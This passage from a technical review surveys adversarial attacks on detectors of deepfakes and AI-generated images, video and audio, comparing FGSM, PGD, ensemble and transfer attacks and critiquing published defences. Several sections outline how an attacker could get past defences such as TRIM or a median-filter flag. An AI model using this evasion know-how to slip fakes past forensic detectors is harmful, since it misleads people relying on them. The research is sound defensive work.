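| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, training on perturbations from several surrogates consistently lowered the success rate of perturbations from other models. With PGD training, the rate fell from 34.2% to 14.4%. Serrano and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse training helps a detector resist unseen and transferred attacks. But the test perturbations came from the same five detectors as the training perturbations, so training on several surrogates usually included perturbations from the attacker's model. A fairer test would have used perturbations from a surrogate left out of training.

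The benchmark also tested detectors trained on two attacks against the third. Compared with training on a single attack, the results were mixed. PGD succeeded 29.7% of the time against detectors trained on FGSM and FPBA together, a clear improvement on just over 50% for detectors trained on either one alone. Training on PGD and FPBA together lowered FGSM's success only slightly, from 31.1% with PGD alone to 29.7%. Adding FGSM to PGD training raised FPBA's success from 29.5% to 35.7%. With one training run per combination, small differences like the last two may be due to chance.

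### Worse results on unfamiliar faces

Retraining mostly raised the attack success rates on Celeb-DF. FGSM training had the worst effect, raising the rate from 53.0% to 66.1% for perturbations from the same model and from 55.8% to 66.0% for those from other models. Only the two kinds of FPBA training lowered both rates, by at most seven points.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted to the attack artefacts in their training data and so did worse on perturbations with a different distribution. This is plausible, but the clue described above should in principle also work on Celeb-DF, since the perturbations came from the same original detectors. If the detectors relied on that clue, they had learned a form of it that worked only on FaceForensics++ images.

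A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM training may have moved most of the detectors' scores on Celeb-DF to one side of the threshold. The AUC can rise even when this happens. The detectors would then misclassify more Celeb-DF images with or without an attack, which would raise the measured success rate even if no attack had become more effective. Reporting the error rate on unaltered Celeb-DF images at the same threshold would have shown whether this happened.

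The paper also reports the attack mitigation rate, which is the relative fall in the success rate after retraining:

(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before

A negative mitigation rate means that retraining made the attack more successful. For the same model on Celeb-DF, FGSM training has a mitigation rate of −36.6%. PGD training has a rate of +10.3%, even though the attacks' average success rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. The success rates are easier to interpret, because an average of ratios can be positive even when the average success rate rises. For example, if one attack falls from 20% to 5% and another rises from 80% to 100%, the average mitigation rate is +25%, while the average success rate rises from 50% to 52.5%.

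Marchiori and colleagues had found that adversarial training did similar harm to simpler classifiers, which distinguished cats from dogs, bikes from motorbikes and men from women. In 20.5% of their comparisons, the adversarially trained model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one. They counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so earlier errors cannot explain the result. Only 1.6% of these failures were white-box cases, and in more than half, both architecture and training data differed.

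However, most of the failures were small in absolute terms. About 73% involved attacks that originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. The mitigation rate is measured relative to the original success rate, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as −100%. The 13-point increase that FGSM training produced on Celeb-DF started from 53%. In Marchiori and colleagues' experiments, attacks with success rates that high made up less than 8% of the failures, and retraining raised their success rates on average by no more than about 6% of the original value.

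## Detectors of AI-generated images, 2024 to 2026

The five detectors in the Thales benchmark look for manipulated faces, but text-to-image models generate entire images, which can show anything. Some detectors of these images are convolutional networks trained end to end, like the ResNet-50 that Carlini and Farid attacked. Others add a small classifier to a large encoder already trained for another purpose, most often CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The CLIP encoder in these detectors is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small square patches and relates them to one another.

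CLIP-based detectors often cope better with images from unfamiliar generators, which could mean that they rely less on faint traces and are harder to fool. Most researchers who attacked them used PGD and other iterated attacks rather than one-step FGSM. One-step FGSM does appear in studies of video and audio detectors.

### CLIP-based detectors under white-box attack

In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues compared four convolutional detectors with four based on CLIP, all trained on the same images. They attacked 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images at two strengths. Their distortion figures imply that pixel values typically changed by less than about 4 grey levels at the lower strength and 8 at the higher.

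When the attacker had the detector's parameters, PGD succeeded on every image against all eight detectors at both strengths. So did an iterated FGSM that randomly resizes the image during the attack, and an attack that averages over blurred and compressed copies. A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and adds to any image, succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that PGD at 8/255 was similarly effective against five other detectors, three of them built on CLIP.

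A large encoder therefore does not protect a detector against an attacker who has the detector's weights. De Rosa and colleagues left out FGSM because a single step is optimal only for very small perturbations. But the success rate was 100% even at the lower strength, so the test was too easy to show how much weaker a single step would have been.

### Transfer between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors

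The perturbations transferred much less well. De Rosa and colleagues found success rates below 46% at the lower strength and below 64% at the higher one when the surrogate was convolutional and the target was based on CLIP, or the reverse.

They attribute this to the frequencies each kind of detector uses. Perturbations computed on convolutional detectors consisted mostly of fine and medium-fine patterns, while those computed on CLIP-based detectors were mostly coarser. To test the explanation, they blurred unattacked images in steps and measured each detector's accuracy. The CLIP-based detector reached its best accuracy with only the coarser part of the spectrum, while the convolutional one also needed a band of finer detail. A perturbation that cancels fine traces would therefore have little effect on a detector that doesn't use them.

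Among the convolutional detectors, perturbations transferred easily between the three that process the image at full resolution in their first layer, but not from these three to the one that immediately halves the resolution. One of the three had a different backbone from the others, so resolution seemed to matter more than the backbone. Mamede and colleagues, by contrast, found that a shared backbone considerably increased transfer among deepfake detectors.

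A larger study contradicts the finding about resolution. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on a full-resolution ResNet-50 and tested them on a ResNet-50 that halves the resolution. The second model's AUC fell to 0.01, even at a budget of 8/255. Their perturbations were probably larger than De Rosa and colleagues', which may explain the difference.

### RAID: seven detectors and an ensemble attack

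RAID is a public set of attacked images for testing new detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images generated by four text-to-image models. They attacked both with ten steps of PGD, each following the sign of a gradient averaged over seven detectors.

Before building the set, they tested how well each detector resists an attacker who lacks its parameters. For this they computed the perturbations on the other six detectors only. The table gives the AUC of each detector:

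| Detector | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, full resolution | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional, judges patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| CLIP with a linear classifier | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, several layers | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
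| CLIP, trained on reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first column comes from a different sample of images than the other columns. The percentages in the paper imply that the detectors' AUCs without an attack were up to 0.05 lower on the images used for the other columns. The first ResNet-50 has the same design as Carlini and Farid's main target. The published version of this ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.46 on these images, slightly worse than guessing, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained it and three other detectors before attacking them.

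Random noise within the same budgets lowered the AUC by 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so image corruption in general does not explain the damage. The attack also pushed detectors towards labelling real photographs "fake", which lowers the AUC more than hiding fakes alone would but does not help someone who only wants to hide a fake. The perturbations are also easy to see at the larger budgets. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their perturbations imperceptible and measured clear structural changes at 16/255 and 32/255.

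With a single surrogate, the attack's success depended on choosing a detector related to the target. At 16/255, perturbations from one CLIP-based detector cut the AUC of the other two CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or less but left both ResNets at 0.93 or more. Averaging over six detectors avoids this choice, because the six always include at least one related to the target.

That also makes the table a high estimate of what an attacker can do against an unknown detector. The finished set, computed on all seven detectors, was less effective against nine detectors from outside the group. At 16/255, the AUCs of seven of the nine fell from a range of 0.70 to 0.89 to a range of 0.56 to 0.75. The AUCs of the other two fell much further, from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. Eddoubi and colleagues say that failing on the set shows a detector is not robust, but that doing well on it is little evidence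 of robustness.

Going from 10 to 30 steps changed the average damage from transferred attacks by at most 4.6 percentage points. The study has no one-step result, so it is unclear how much of the damage FGSM would have done with the same ensemble. The ensemble appears to matter more than the number of steps, and an attacker could also average the gradients of several surrogates in a single step.

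### After social-media processing

An uploaded picture has usually been resized and recompressed by the time it reaches the detector. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) simulated this processing for four detectors, two convolutional and two based on CLIP. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50, which is close to what social platforms commonly do. Heavy processing adds blur and noise, shrinks the image to half its size and uses JPEG quality 20. They did not upload images to real platforms because doing so would have broken the terms of service and a platform can change its compression at any time.

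The attacker in this study has no access to the target's parameters. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and PGD and its variants took ten steps. The test set had 750 photographs and 750 generated images, and the attacks altered both. The table gives the average AUC of the four detectors:

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD, one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
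| PGD, three surrogates | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| PGD, three surrogates, random resizing | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
| Universal perturbation, three surrogates | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

The values in the attacked rows are averages of the paper's results on its three image collections, and the first column agrees with the paper's text. The paper's main table gives much lower values for some attacks, such as 0.001 instead of 0.140 for PGD with three surrogates, and its list of findings gives about 0.0 for the strongest attack. The main table matches the averages for only one of the four detectors. The lower values for the other three would make sense if the surrogates had included the target detector, but the paper does not explain the difference.

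Medium processing reversed much of the effect of most attacks, but hardly affected the one with random resizing, which was designed to find perturbations that survive a change of size. Even after heavy processing, that attack left the detectors slightly worse than guessing. However, heavy processing alone reduced the AUC to 0.666, with two of the four detectors close to guessing on unattacked images.

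Some of the advantage of random resizing may come from larger changes to the image, as it did for Hussain and colleagues' attack on videos. All the attacks had the same budget, but the distortion figures imply a typical change of about 6.7 grey levels with random resizing and 5 without. Larger changes cannot explain the gain from using three surrogates instead of one, because those two attacks changed the images by the same amount.

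How well the attack transferred also depended on which detector the perturbations came from. Perturbations computed on a full-resolution ResNet-50 cut a ConvNeXt detector's AUC from 0.856 to 0.007, while perturbations computed on the ConvNeXt left the ResNet's AUC at 0.764. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same imbalance between detectors of the same two designs. A low transfer rate from one detector to another therefore isn't evidence that the reverse attack would fail.

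Eddoubi and colleagues also compressed their attacked images at JPEG quality 75. At 16/255, the combined loss of AUC stayed between 56% and 83% for the convolutional detectors, but fell from 87–98% to 45–67% for the CLIP-based ones. This looks like the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts, since JPEG mainly removes fine patterns. But compression also makes convolutional detectors worse at recognising unattacked fakes, and the comparison includes no compressed images without an attack, so the loss caused by compression can't be separated from the loss caused by the attack.

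### Commercial detectors

Mavali and colleagues also attacked HIVE, a commercial detector with a public web interface. They computed perturbations on all four of their own detectors, using PGD with random resizing, and submitted 200 images:

| Budget | AUC | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.989 | 99% |
| 4/255 | 0.868 | 62% |
| 8/255 | 0.766 | 30% |

HIVE's developers confirmed the results. HIVE resisted the attack far better than the four academic detectors, but the attacker knew nothing about its design, which would weaken any transfer attack. The last column overstates the danger from someone who only hides fakes, because the attack also raised the "fake" scores of photographs, and keeping false alarms at 5% then required a higher threshold for calling an image fake.

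On one of the two image collections, the attack mostly made photographs look fake. At HIVE's recommended threshold, the detector recognised 72% of the fakes at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, while its accuracy on photographs fell from 82.0% to 69.4%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that a strong perturbation can resemble the traces that an image generator leaves.

In a smaller test with 50 fakes and 50 photographs, Eddoubi and colleagues submitted RAID images to HIVE and to Sightengine, another commercial service. Sightengine recognised 66% of the unaltered fakes and none of the attacked ones. HIVE's rate fell from 60% to 44%, a difference of eight images. Eddoubi and colleagues do not state which of their three budgets they used. HIVE's 60% without an attack is far below its near-perfect score in the other test, perhaps because these images were crops of only 256 by 256 pixels.

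These tests show that perturbations can transfer to products in actual use. They are too small to rank the products, and neither included FGSM.

### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

Some detectors exploit the way latent diffusion models produce images and have no trained classifier to attack. Such a model generates a compact code, called a latent, which a decoder D turns into pixels. A matching encoder E turns pixels into a latent, and E and D together form an autoencoder.

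A picture that came out of the decoder can usually pass through the encoder and decoder again with little change. A photograph loses more, because there may be no latent that represents it exactly. AEROBLADE, one of these detectors, therefore computes the reconstruction error

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where d is LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is itself computed by a neural network. If the error is low, the image counts as generated. Other detectors of this type correct the error for plain backgrounds, which are easy to reconstruct in any image.

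Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) point out in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that a detector without a classifier still has a gradient. The encoder, the decoder and LPIPS are all differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel affects the reconstruction error, then raise a fake's error until it resembles that of a photograph.

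The attacker also usually already has the necessary parameters. To recognise an image, the detector needs the autoencoder that produced it or a similar one, and anyone who generated the image with an open model has that autoencoder. An attacker who used a proprietary generator would not, and would depend on perturbations transferring from another autoencoder.

The researchers attacked 300 generated images and compared them with 100 unaltered photographs, using PGD with 20 steps and budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. The AUC of all three detectors tested generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. The attack ran on the autoencoder alone, so the same altered images worked against all three detectors. It also transferred between the autoencoders of three generators.

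Raising the reconstruction error directly worked better than pushing the latent away from its original value, but the changes were easier to see. At 3/255, the LPIPS distance from the original image was about 0.38 for the direct attack and 0.24 for the latent attack. Light JPEG compression slightly improved detection by damaging the perturbation, but heavier compression cancelled this benefit by making the detectors less accurate.

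One of the detectors has a second score, which measures how well the diffusion model can restore the latent after noise is added. In a test on 100 generated images, this score became more useful as the attack grew stronger, because the perturbation moved images away from anything the model would produce. The score helped much less against the direct attack.

### Video: one grey level, and FGSM against PGD

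Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, tested video detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips. Using PGD and searches that query the detector, they hid nearly every generated clip from the detectors not built to resist attacks, while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. For the STREAM detector, they estimate that half of the generated clips would change label with a change of 0.08 grey levels or less, about a twelfth of the smallest change that an 8-bit file can store.

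Four of the detectors also labelled nearly every real clip as fake after a change of one grey level. Carlini and Farid had found it harder to get real images classified as fake than fake images classified as real. For political footage, making a real clip look fake to a detector may matter as much as hiding a fake, since it gives a politician an excuse to dismiss a genuine recording.

Some video detectors read motion vectors, which a compressed file uses to record where each block of pixels was in the previous frame. The gradient of these vectors with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the best-matching block the same. FGSM therefore has no direction in which to change the pixels, and the detector can look robust. This is gradient masking caused by the input format, without any adversarial training. But the best match is often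 only 0.15 to 0.34 grey levels better than the second-best, and Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated that only 5% to 11% of blocks are certain to keep their motion vector when pixel values change by one level. They searched for attacks by running the actual compression software instead of following gradients, and found that these detectors are vulnerable too.

A direct comparison of FGSM with PGD comes from *CAM-VFD* (2026), which presents a video detector with separate streams for appearance, motion and depth. Its accuracy without an attack was 99.74%. PGD took 20 steps:

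| Budget | FGSM, appearance only | PGD, appearance only | FGSM, all streams | PGD, all streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 96.4% | – | 95.2% | – |
| 4/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.2% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 77.7% |

PGD was stronger at both budgets, but by less than five percentage points. The paper attributes the detector's robustness to its several streams, since an attack on the appearance stream leaves the others untouched. Yet attacking all streams lowered accuracy by less than four additional points, so untouched streams cannot be the main reason. An accuracy of 77.7% after 20 steps at 8/255 is also hard to reconcile with the collapse of other video detectors at 1/255. Misleading gradients would explain both the high accuracy and the small gap between the attacks. A transfer or query attack could test this explanation.

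Leaving the other streams untouched is also unrealistic if the detector computes them from the same frames. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations*, a project presented in Genoa in 2026, found that altering the frames alone corrupted the motion stream, because the detector recalculated motion from the altered frames, and that this made such detectors severely vulnerable to PGD. The project compared FGSM, PGD and two other attacks at equal visible distortion, but its abstract gives no numerical results. Convolutional detectors that process single frames failed under all four attacks. Vision transformers resisted all but the most aggressive attacks, unlike the CLIP-based image detectors that De Rosa and colleagues attacked.

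*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) also compares FGSM with PGD in a white-box attack on three video detectors. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged videos that are fake. A detector based on CLIP scored 0.495 under FGSM and 0.249 under PGD. The other two scored 0.213 and 0.583 under FGSM, and 0.182 and 0.501 under PGD. These attacks changed the network's internal representation of the video rather than its pixels. An uploader controls only the pixels, and there may be no video that produces the altered representation.

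### Audio: unequal budgets

FGSM works on sound in the same way, with the samples of the recording in place of pixel values. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested twelve detectors of synthetic speech on five datasets. Six of them analyse the raw recording. The others analyse a spectrogram, an image of how the sound's frequencies change over time. The table gives the average AUC:

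| Detectors | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Spectrogram | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

PGD was much stronger than FGSM on raw recordings, even though its maximum budget was smaller. The FGSM budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 and the PGD budgets from 0.003 to 0.06. The gap would probably have been wider with equal budgets. The paper doesn't explain how the results for different budgets were combined, so the size of the gap means little.

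The spectrogram results, which show no advantage for PGD, appear to contain an error. On one dataset, each detector has exactly the same AUC under FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. For all four attacks, the sixth detector's results also match the average of the other five. These measurements can't be used to compare FGSM and PGD until someone corrects or repeats them.

Many of the detectors also failed against attacks that used no gradients. Random noise reduced the average AUC of the raw-recording detectors from 0.75 to 0.52, and shifting the pitch reduced it to 0.57. These changes are often more audible than an adversarial perturbation, but an attacker needs no knowledge of the detector to make them.

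## Defences built for detectors, and how they were tested

Some defences retrain the detector, while others add a step before or after it. An attacker who has the retrained detector's weights can compute a new gradient on it. If the defence adds a step, the attacker has to compute the gradient through that step too, and many published tests don't include this attack.

### Attacking through a defence

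Suppose two neighbouring pixel values in a fake image are equal, and a detector gives the image a logit of 1 for "fake". The logit has a slope of +60 for the first value and −20 for the second. With a perturbation limit of 0.03, FGSM lowers the first value by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03. The logit falls by 0.03 × (60 + 20) = 2.4, to −1.4, so the detector classifies the fake as real.

The defender now replaces both values with their average before running the detector. Averaging leaves the unaltered image the same and cancels the two FGSM changes, so this defence would look perfect in a test on stored FGSM images.

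An attacker who includes the averaging in the gradient calculation gets different slopes. The logit rises at a rate of 60 − 20 = 40 with the average, and each value contributes half of the average, so both slopes are +20. FGSM therefore lowers both values, and averaging does not undo the change:

| Perturbation | Logit without the defence | Logit with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
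| Computed on the detector alone | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| Computed through the defence | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The defence halves the largest fall in the logit, from 2.4 to 1.2, but the test on stored images greatly overstated its value.

If the added step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as Hussain and colleagues did with their transformations. If the step has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a similar one that does. Gandhi and Jain tried two defences. They tested Lipschitz regularisation against attacks computed on the regularised detector, but they did not test Deep Image Prior against attacks computed through the rebuilding step.

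Four more recent defences compare as follows:

| Defence | What it changes | Attacks it faced | Attack through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CLIP encoder | The features the detector uses | PGD and four other attacks at 8/255 | Yes, by other researchers, who broke it |
| Label reversal | The label, after checks on the output | Six attacks, most at 8/255 | Only on the first of two stages |
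| Frequency statistics | The features the detector uses | Images generated to fool other classifiers | One preliminary attack |
| Median filter | No labels, but flags attacked images | FGSM, its iterated form and PGD | None |

### Robust CLIP features

Mavali and colleagues defended UnivFD, a detector made of a CLIP encoder and a linear classifier. They replaced the encoder with RobustCLIP, which other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned so that small perturbations hardly change its features, and retrained only the linear classifier. The defence therefore requires no adversarial training of the detector itself and adds no step when the detector runs.

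They tested encoders fine-tuned at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks all had a budget of 8/255, and the table gives the AUC:

| Attack | Standard encoder | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| PGD, three surrogates | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| PGD, three surrogates, random resizing | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Universal perturbation, three surrogates | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
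| Up to 500 queries to the target | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

For the attack with random resizing, the paper's text gives higher values for the robust encoders, 0.689 and 0.757, but the improvement is large with either set of values. AUC on unaltered images fell by 0.031 or 0.070, although accuracy at the usual threshold rose slightly with the 2/255 encoder, from 80.9% to 82.7%.

The attacks with three surrogates are transfer attacks, so they do not test what happens when the attacker has the defended detector. It is unclear whether the first PGD row tests this. The standard detector's AUC in that row, 0.001, is far below its AUC under PGD from any other detector, so Mavali and colleagues probably computed those perturbations on the standard detector. They do not say whether they recomputed them for the robust versions. They present the defence as a preliminary demonstration and do not claim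 it is the best available.

*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports white-box attacks on the same defence. The detector with the 2/255 encoder classified 81.0% of images from ProGAN correctly when they were unaltered, but only 3.4% under PGD and 1.9% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, a collection of photographs and images from eight generators, the figures were 79.8%, 11.2% and 8.2%. The protection that Mavali and colleagues measured therefore holds mainly against attackers who don't have the defended detector's weights.

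Two details make the white-box results less conclusive. The attack budget of 8/255 was two to four times the budget used to train the encoders, so the defence might still work against smaller perturbations. The detectors with the 2/255 and 4/255 encoders also have the same accuracy as each other, both on unaltered ProGAN images and under PGD, which is surprising for two differently trained encoders. The researchers may have loaded the same weights twice.

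### Reversing suspicious labels

Zhang and colleagues first tried ordinary adversarial training on four detectors. In most cases, accuracy on unaltered images ended near 50%. Under PGD training, the loss stayed around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that always gives both classes a probability of 50%. Reducing the perturbation budget used in training to 1/255 did not help. A network of the same kind trained to distinguish dogs from cats did not collapse this way. The traces that detectors depend on may be so faint that even a very small perturbation can erase them, leaving the detector little to learn from.

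The alternative from Zhang and colleagues, called TRIM, needs no training. It tries to recognise images that have fooled the detector and then reverses their labels. The first stage uses the entropy of the detector's output,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The entropy is 0 when the detector is certain and highest when both classes have a probability of 50%. Zhang and colleagues noticed that white-box attacks tend to produce extremely confident mistakes, while query attacks leave images close to the boundary. TRIM therefore reverses the label whenever the entropy is unusually low or unusually high.

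For the ResNet-50 detector, TRIM's entropy limits are 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.1. With natural logarithms, TRIM keeps the detector's label only if the two logits differ by between about 3.9 and 38. An image that the detector rates 95% fake has an entropy of 0.20, which is above the upper limit, so TRIM labels it real.

If the entropy is within the limits, the second stage blurs, crops and mirrors the image at random and runs the detector again. It compares the probabilities before (p) and after (q) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

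D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

and reverses the label if D exceeds 1. For example, if an image is rated 99% real before these changes and 30% real after them, D is about 1.14, and TRIM relabels it as fake. The two detectors most sensitive to fine detail use only mirroring, because blurring and resizing would destroy the traces they need.

With TRIM, accuracy under attack averaged 92.0% on ProGAN and 84.0% on GenImage across four detectors and six attacks. The next best defence on each dataset reached 58.1% and 55.1%, respectively. TRIM lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points on ProGAN and by 3.4 to 10.1 on GenImage. It runs the detector at most twice per image, so it should take little time, but Zhang and colleagues give no timings. They also had to set the thresholds by hand for each detector and, for one detector, separately for each dataset.

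The ResNet-50 detector classified 100% of PGD images correctly with TRIM, compared with 98.9% of unaltered ProGAN images. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones is a warning sign, which Kurakin and colleagues also found with label leaking. It happens here because TRIM is designed to reverse mistakes that look like those caused by a standard attack. An attacker who knows TRIM's rule can avoid causing such mistakes.

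Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and tested two attacks meant to keep the entropy normal. One was PGD with a budget of only 1/255, and the other was the C&W attack with κ = 0. The table gives accuracy averaged over both attacks:

| Detector | ProGAN, first stage only | ProGAN, both stages | GenImage, first stage only | GenImage, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot (ResNet-50) | 19.4% | 91.5% | 18.2% | 77.2% |
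| UnivFD (CLIP) | 25.3% | 87.5% | 14.0% | 57.8% |
| FreqNet (high frequencies) | 24.6% | 72.1% | 36.8% | 78.8% |
| NPR (neighbouring pixels) | 26.9% | 90.3% | 30.7% | 87.7% |

The first stage failed against attacks that accounted for it, even indirectly. The second stage restored much of the accuracy, but neither attack was designed to get past it. An attacker targeting all of TRIM would aim for a moderately confident "real" rating that also persists after blurring, cropping and mirroring. Hussain and colleagues' method of averaging gradients over random transformations is suited to this.

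An easier attack may not need to fool the original detector. Lowering a fake's rating from 99% to 95% fake would be enough for the first stage to relabel it as real. The published tests do not cover this weakness, because every attack in them was designed to push images across the detector's own boundary.

### Purifying the image

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the detector runs. Zhang and colleagues tested DiffPure, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, and found that it lowered the detectors' accuracy on images that had not been attacked from between 92% and 100% to between 50% and 67%. This is probably because rebuilding removes the original generator's traces from fake images and adds the diffusion model's traces to real photographs.

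TPAP, another purifier, takes a network that has catastrophically overfitted to FGSM training and uses FGSM steps on it to undo unknown perturbations. With UnivFD on ProGAN, accuracy was 98.7% under PGD but 56.3% under AutoAttack, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.8% to 71.3%. With the other detectors, TPAP was little better than guessing.

A third approach uses purification only to flag attacked images. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied it after entering a deepfake competition at ImageCLEF 2026, an evaluation campaign. They replaced each pixel value with the median of the nine values in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood and measured

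|f(T(x)) − f(x)|

where f is the detector's logit for "fake" and T is the median filter. A fine perturbation loses much of its effect under the filter, so the logit should change more for an attacked image than for an ordinary one.

Kim and colleagues compared six detectors with the same CLIP encoder but different fine-tuning. EFFORT, a detector that confines its fine-tuning to selected directions in the encoder's weights, gave the clearest signal. The AUC here measures how well the change in the logit separates attacked images from others:

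| Attacked images | Uncompressed | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entries | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Reenactments | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The competition entries carried PGD perturbations of at most 2/255, computed on twelve detectors including EFFORT. The other three groups contained FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD images computed on other detectors. The signal disappeared at JPEG quality 70 and below. Mavali and colleagues simulate medium social-media processing with quality 50, so the filter would probably not help with most uploaded images.

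The filter needs only one extra run of the detector, and Kim and colleagues see it as a supplement to a classifier. It does not show whether a flagged image is real or fake. They did not compute an attack through the filter, and they acknowledge that an attacker who targets EFFORT might evade both the detector and the flag. Such an attack looks feasible because the median is always one of the nine input values, so the gradient can pass through to that pixel. The attacker would add a loss term to keep the logit the same before and after filtering.

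Two of the team's earlier ideas failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One measured how cropping an image changed the outputs of eight detectors, and separated attacked images from clean fakes with an AUC of 0.98. But compression had much the same effect as an attack, and in the competition's test set the method wrongly flagged 87% of the most heavily compressed images. The other looked for unusual internal features in a detector. It was perfect in a pilot with 100 images per category, but caught none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images when the researchers refitted it to the full test set.

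### Higher-order frequency statistics

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, changed the features that a detector uses. They added four statistics of the image's frequency strengths: the mean, the variance, the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and the kurtosis,

E[(v − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where v is a frequency strength, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. The kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. Take 100 strengths, half of them +1 and half −1, with a kurtosis of 1. Changing one to +10 and another, from the other half, to −10 raises the kurtosis to about 23.

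Image generators can leave spikes of this kind in the spectrum when they enlarge small grids of values into full pictures. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that attacks guided by ordinary classifiers change what the picture shows and its simpler statistics, but that nothing in that guidance favours removing the spikes.

They tested this on an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024, in which the attacker adjusts the weights of an image generator until its pictures fool a surrogate classifier while still matching a text prompt such as "a smiling face". Because this attack doesn't add a perturbation to an existing image, the results give little information about FGSM or any other attack with a pixel budget.

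This attack had caused a worst loss of recall (the share of fakes caught) of 88.4% for a detector based on the frequency spectrum. With the new statistics, the loss on the same images was 9.8%. The loss fell from 70.9% to 15.0% for the ResNet-50 detector that Carlini and Farid had attacked, but only from 72.8% to 58.6% for a third detector, which already judged small patches separately.

Shahjahan and colleagues' main result is that the accuracy of D³, a recent detector, rose from 81.9% to 97.15% on one set of attacked images. But they changed several things at once. They used the published weights for the original D³ but trained the new version on images that included unattacked fakes and photographs from the attack study's own collection. They also added a third input, the noise left after removing the picture's content.

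They credit kurtosis because versions with only the first one, two or three statistics reached 85.3%, 79.0% and 79.6%. But in D³, the module as described computes each feature's statistics across three values, one from each input, rather than across the image's spectrum. The standard kurtosis of any three numbers that are not all equal is exactly 1.5, so it cannot carry information about an image here, and the gain in D³ probably has another cause. This objection does not apply to the other detectors, whose statistics come from many frequency strengths.

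The researchers also tested the new D³ against the pixel perturbations in RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues' set of attacked images. Its average precision rose only from 0.857 to 0.8725. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, averaged over thresholds. Random scores give a value equal to the share of fakes in the test, which would be about 0.80 if the researchers kept RAID's ratio of four fakes to every photograph.

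Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their main tests because its images score over three times worse on a measure of realism. For the same reason, they consider noise-based attacks a lesser threat. But RAID's perturbation budgets go up to 32/255, and other attacks have fooled detectors with changes of a single grey level. RAID also contains a lot of abstract art, which may lower its realism score even without perturbation.

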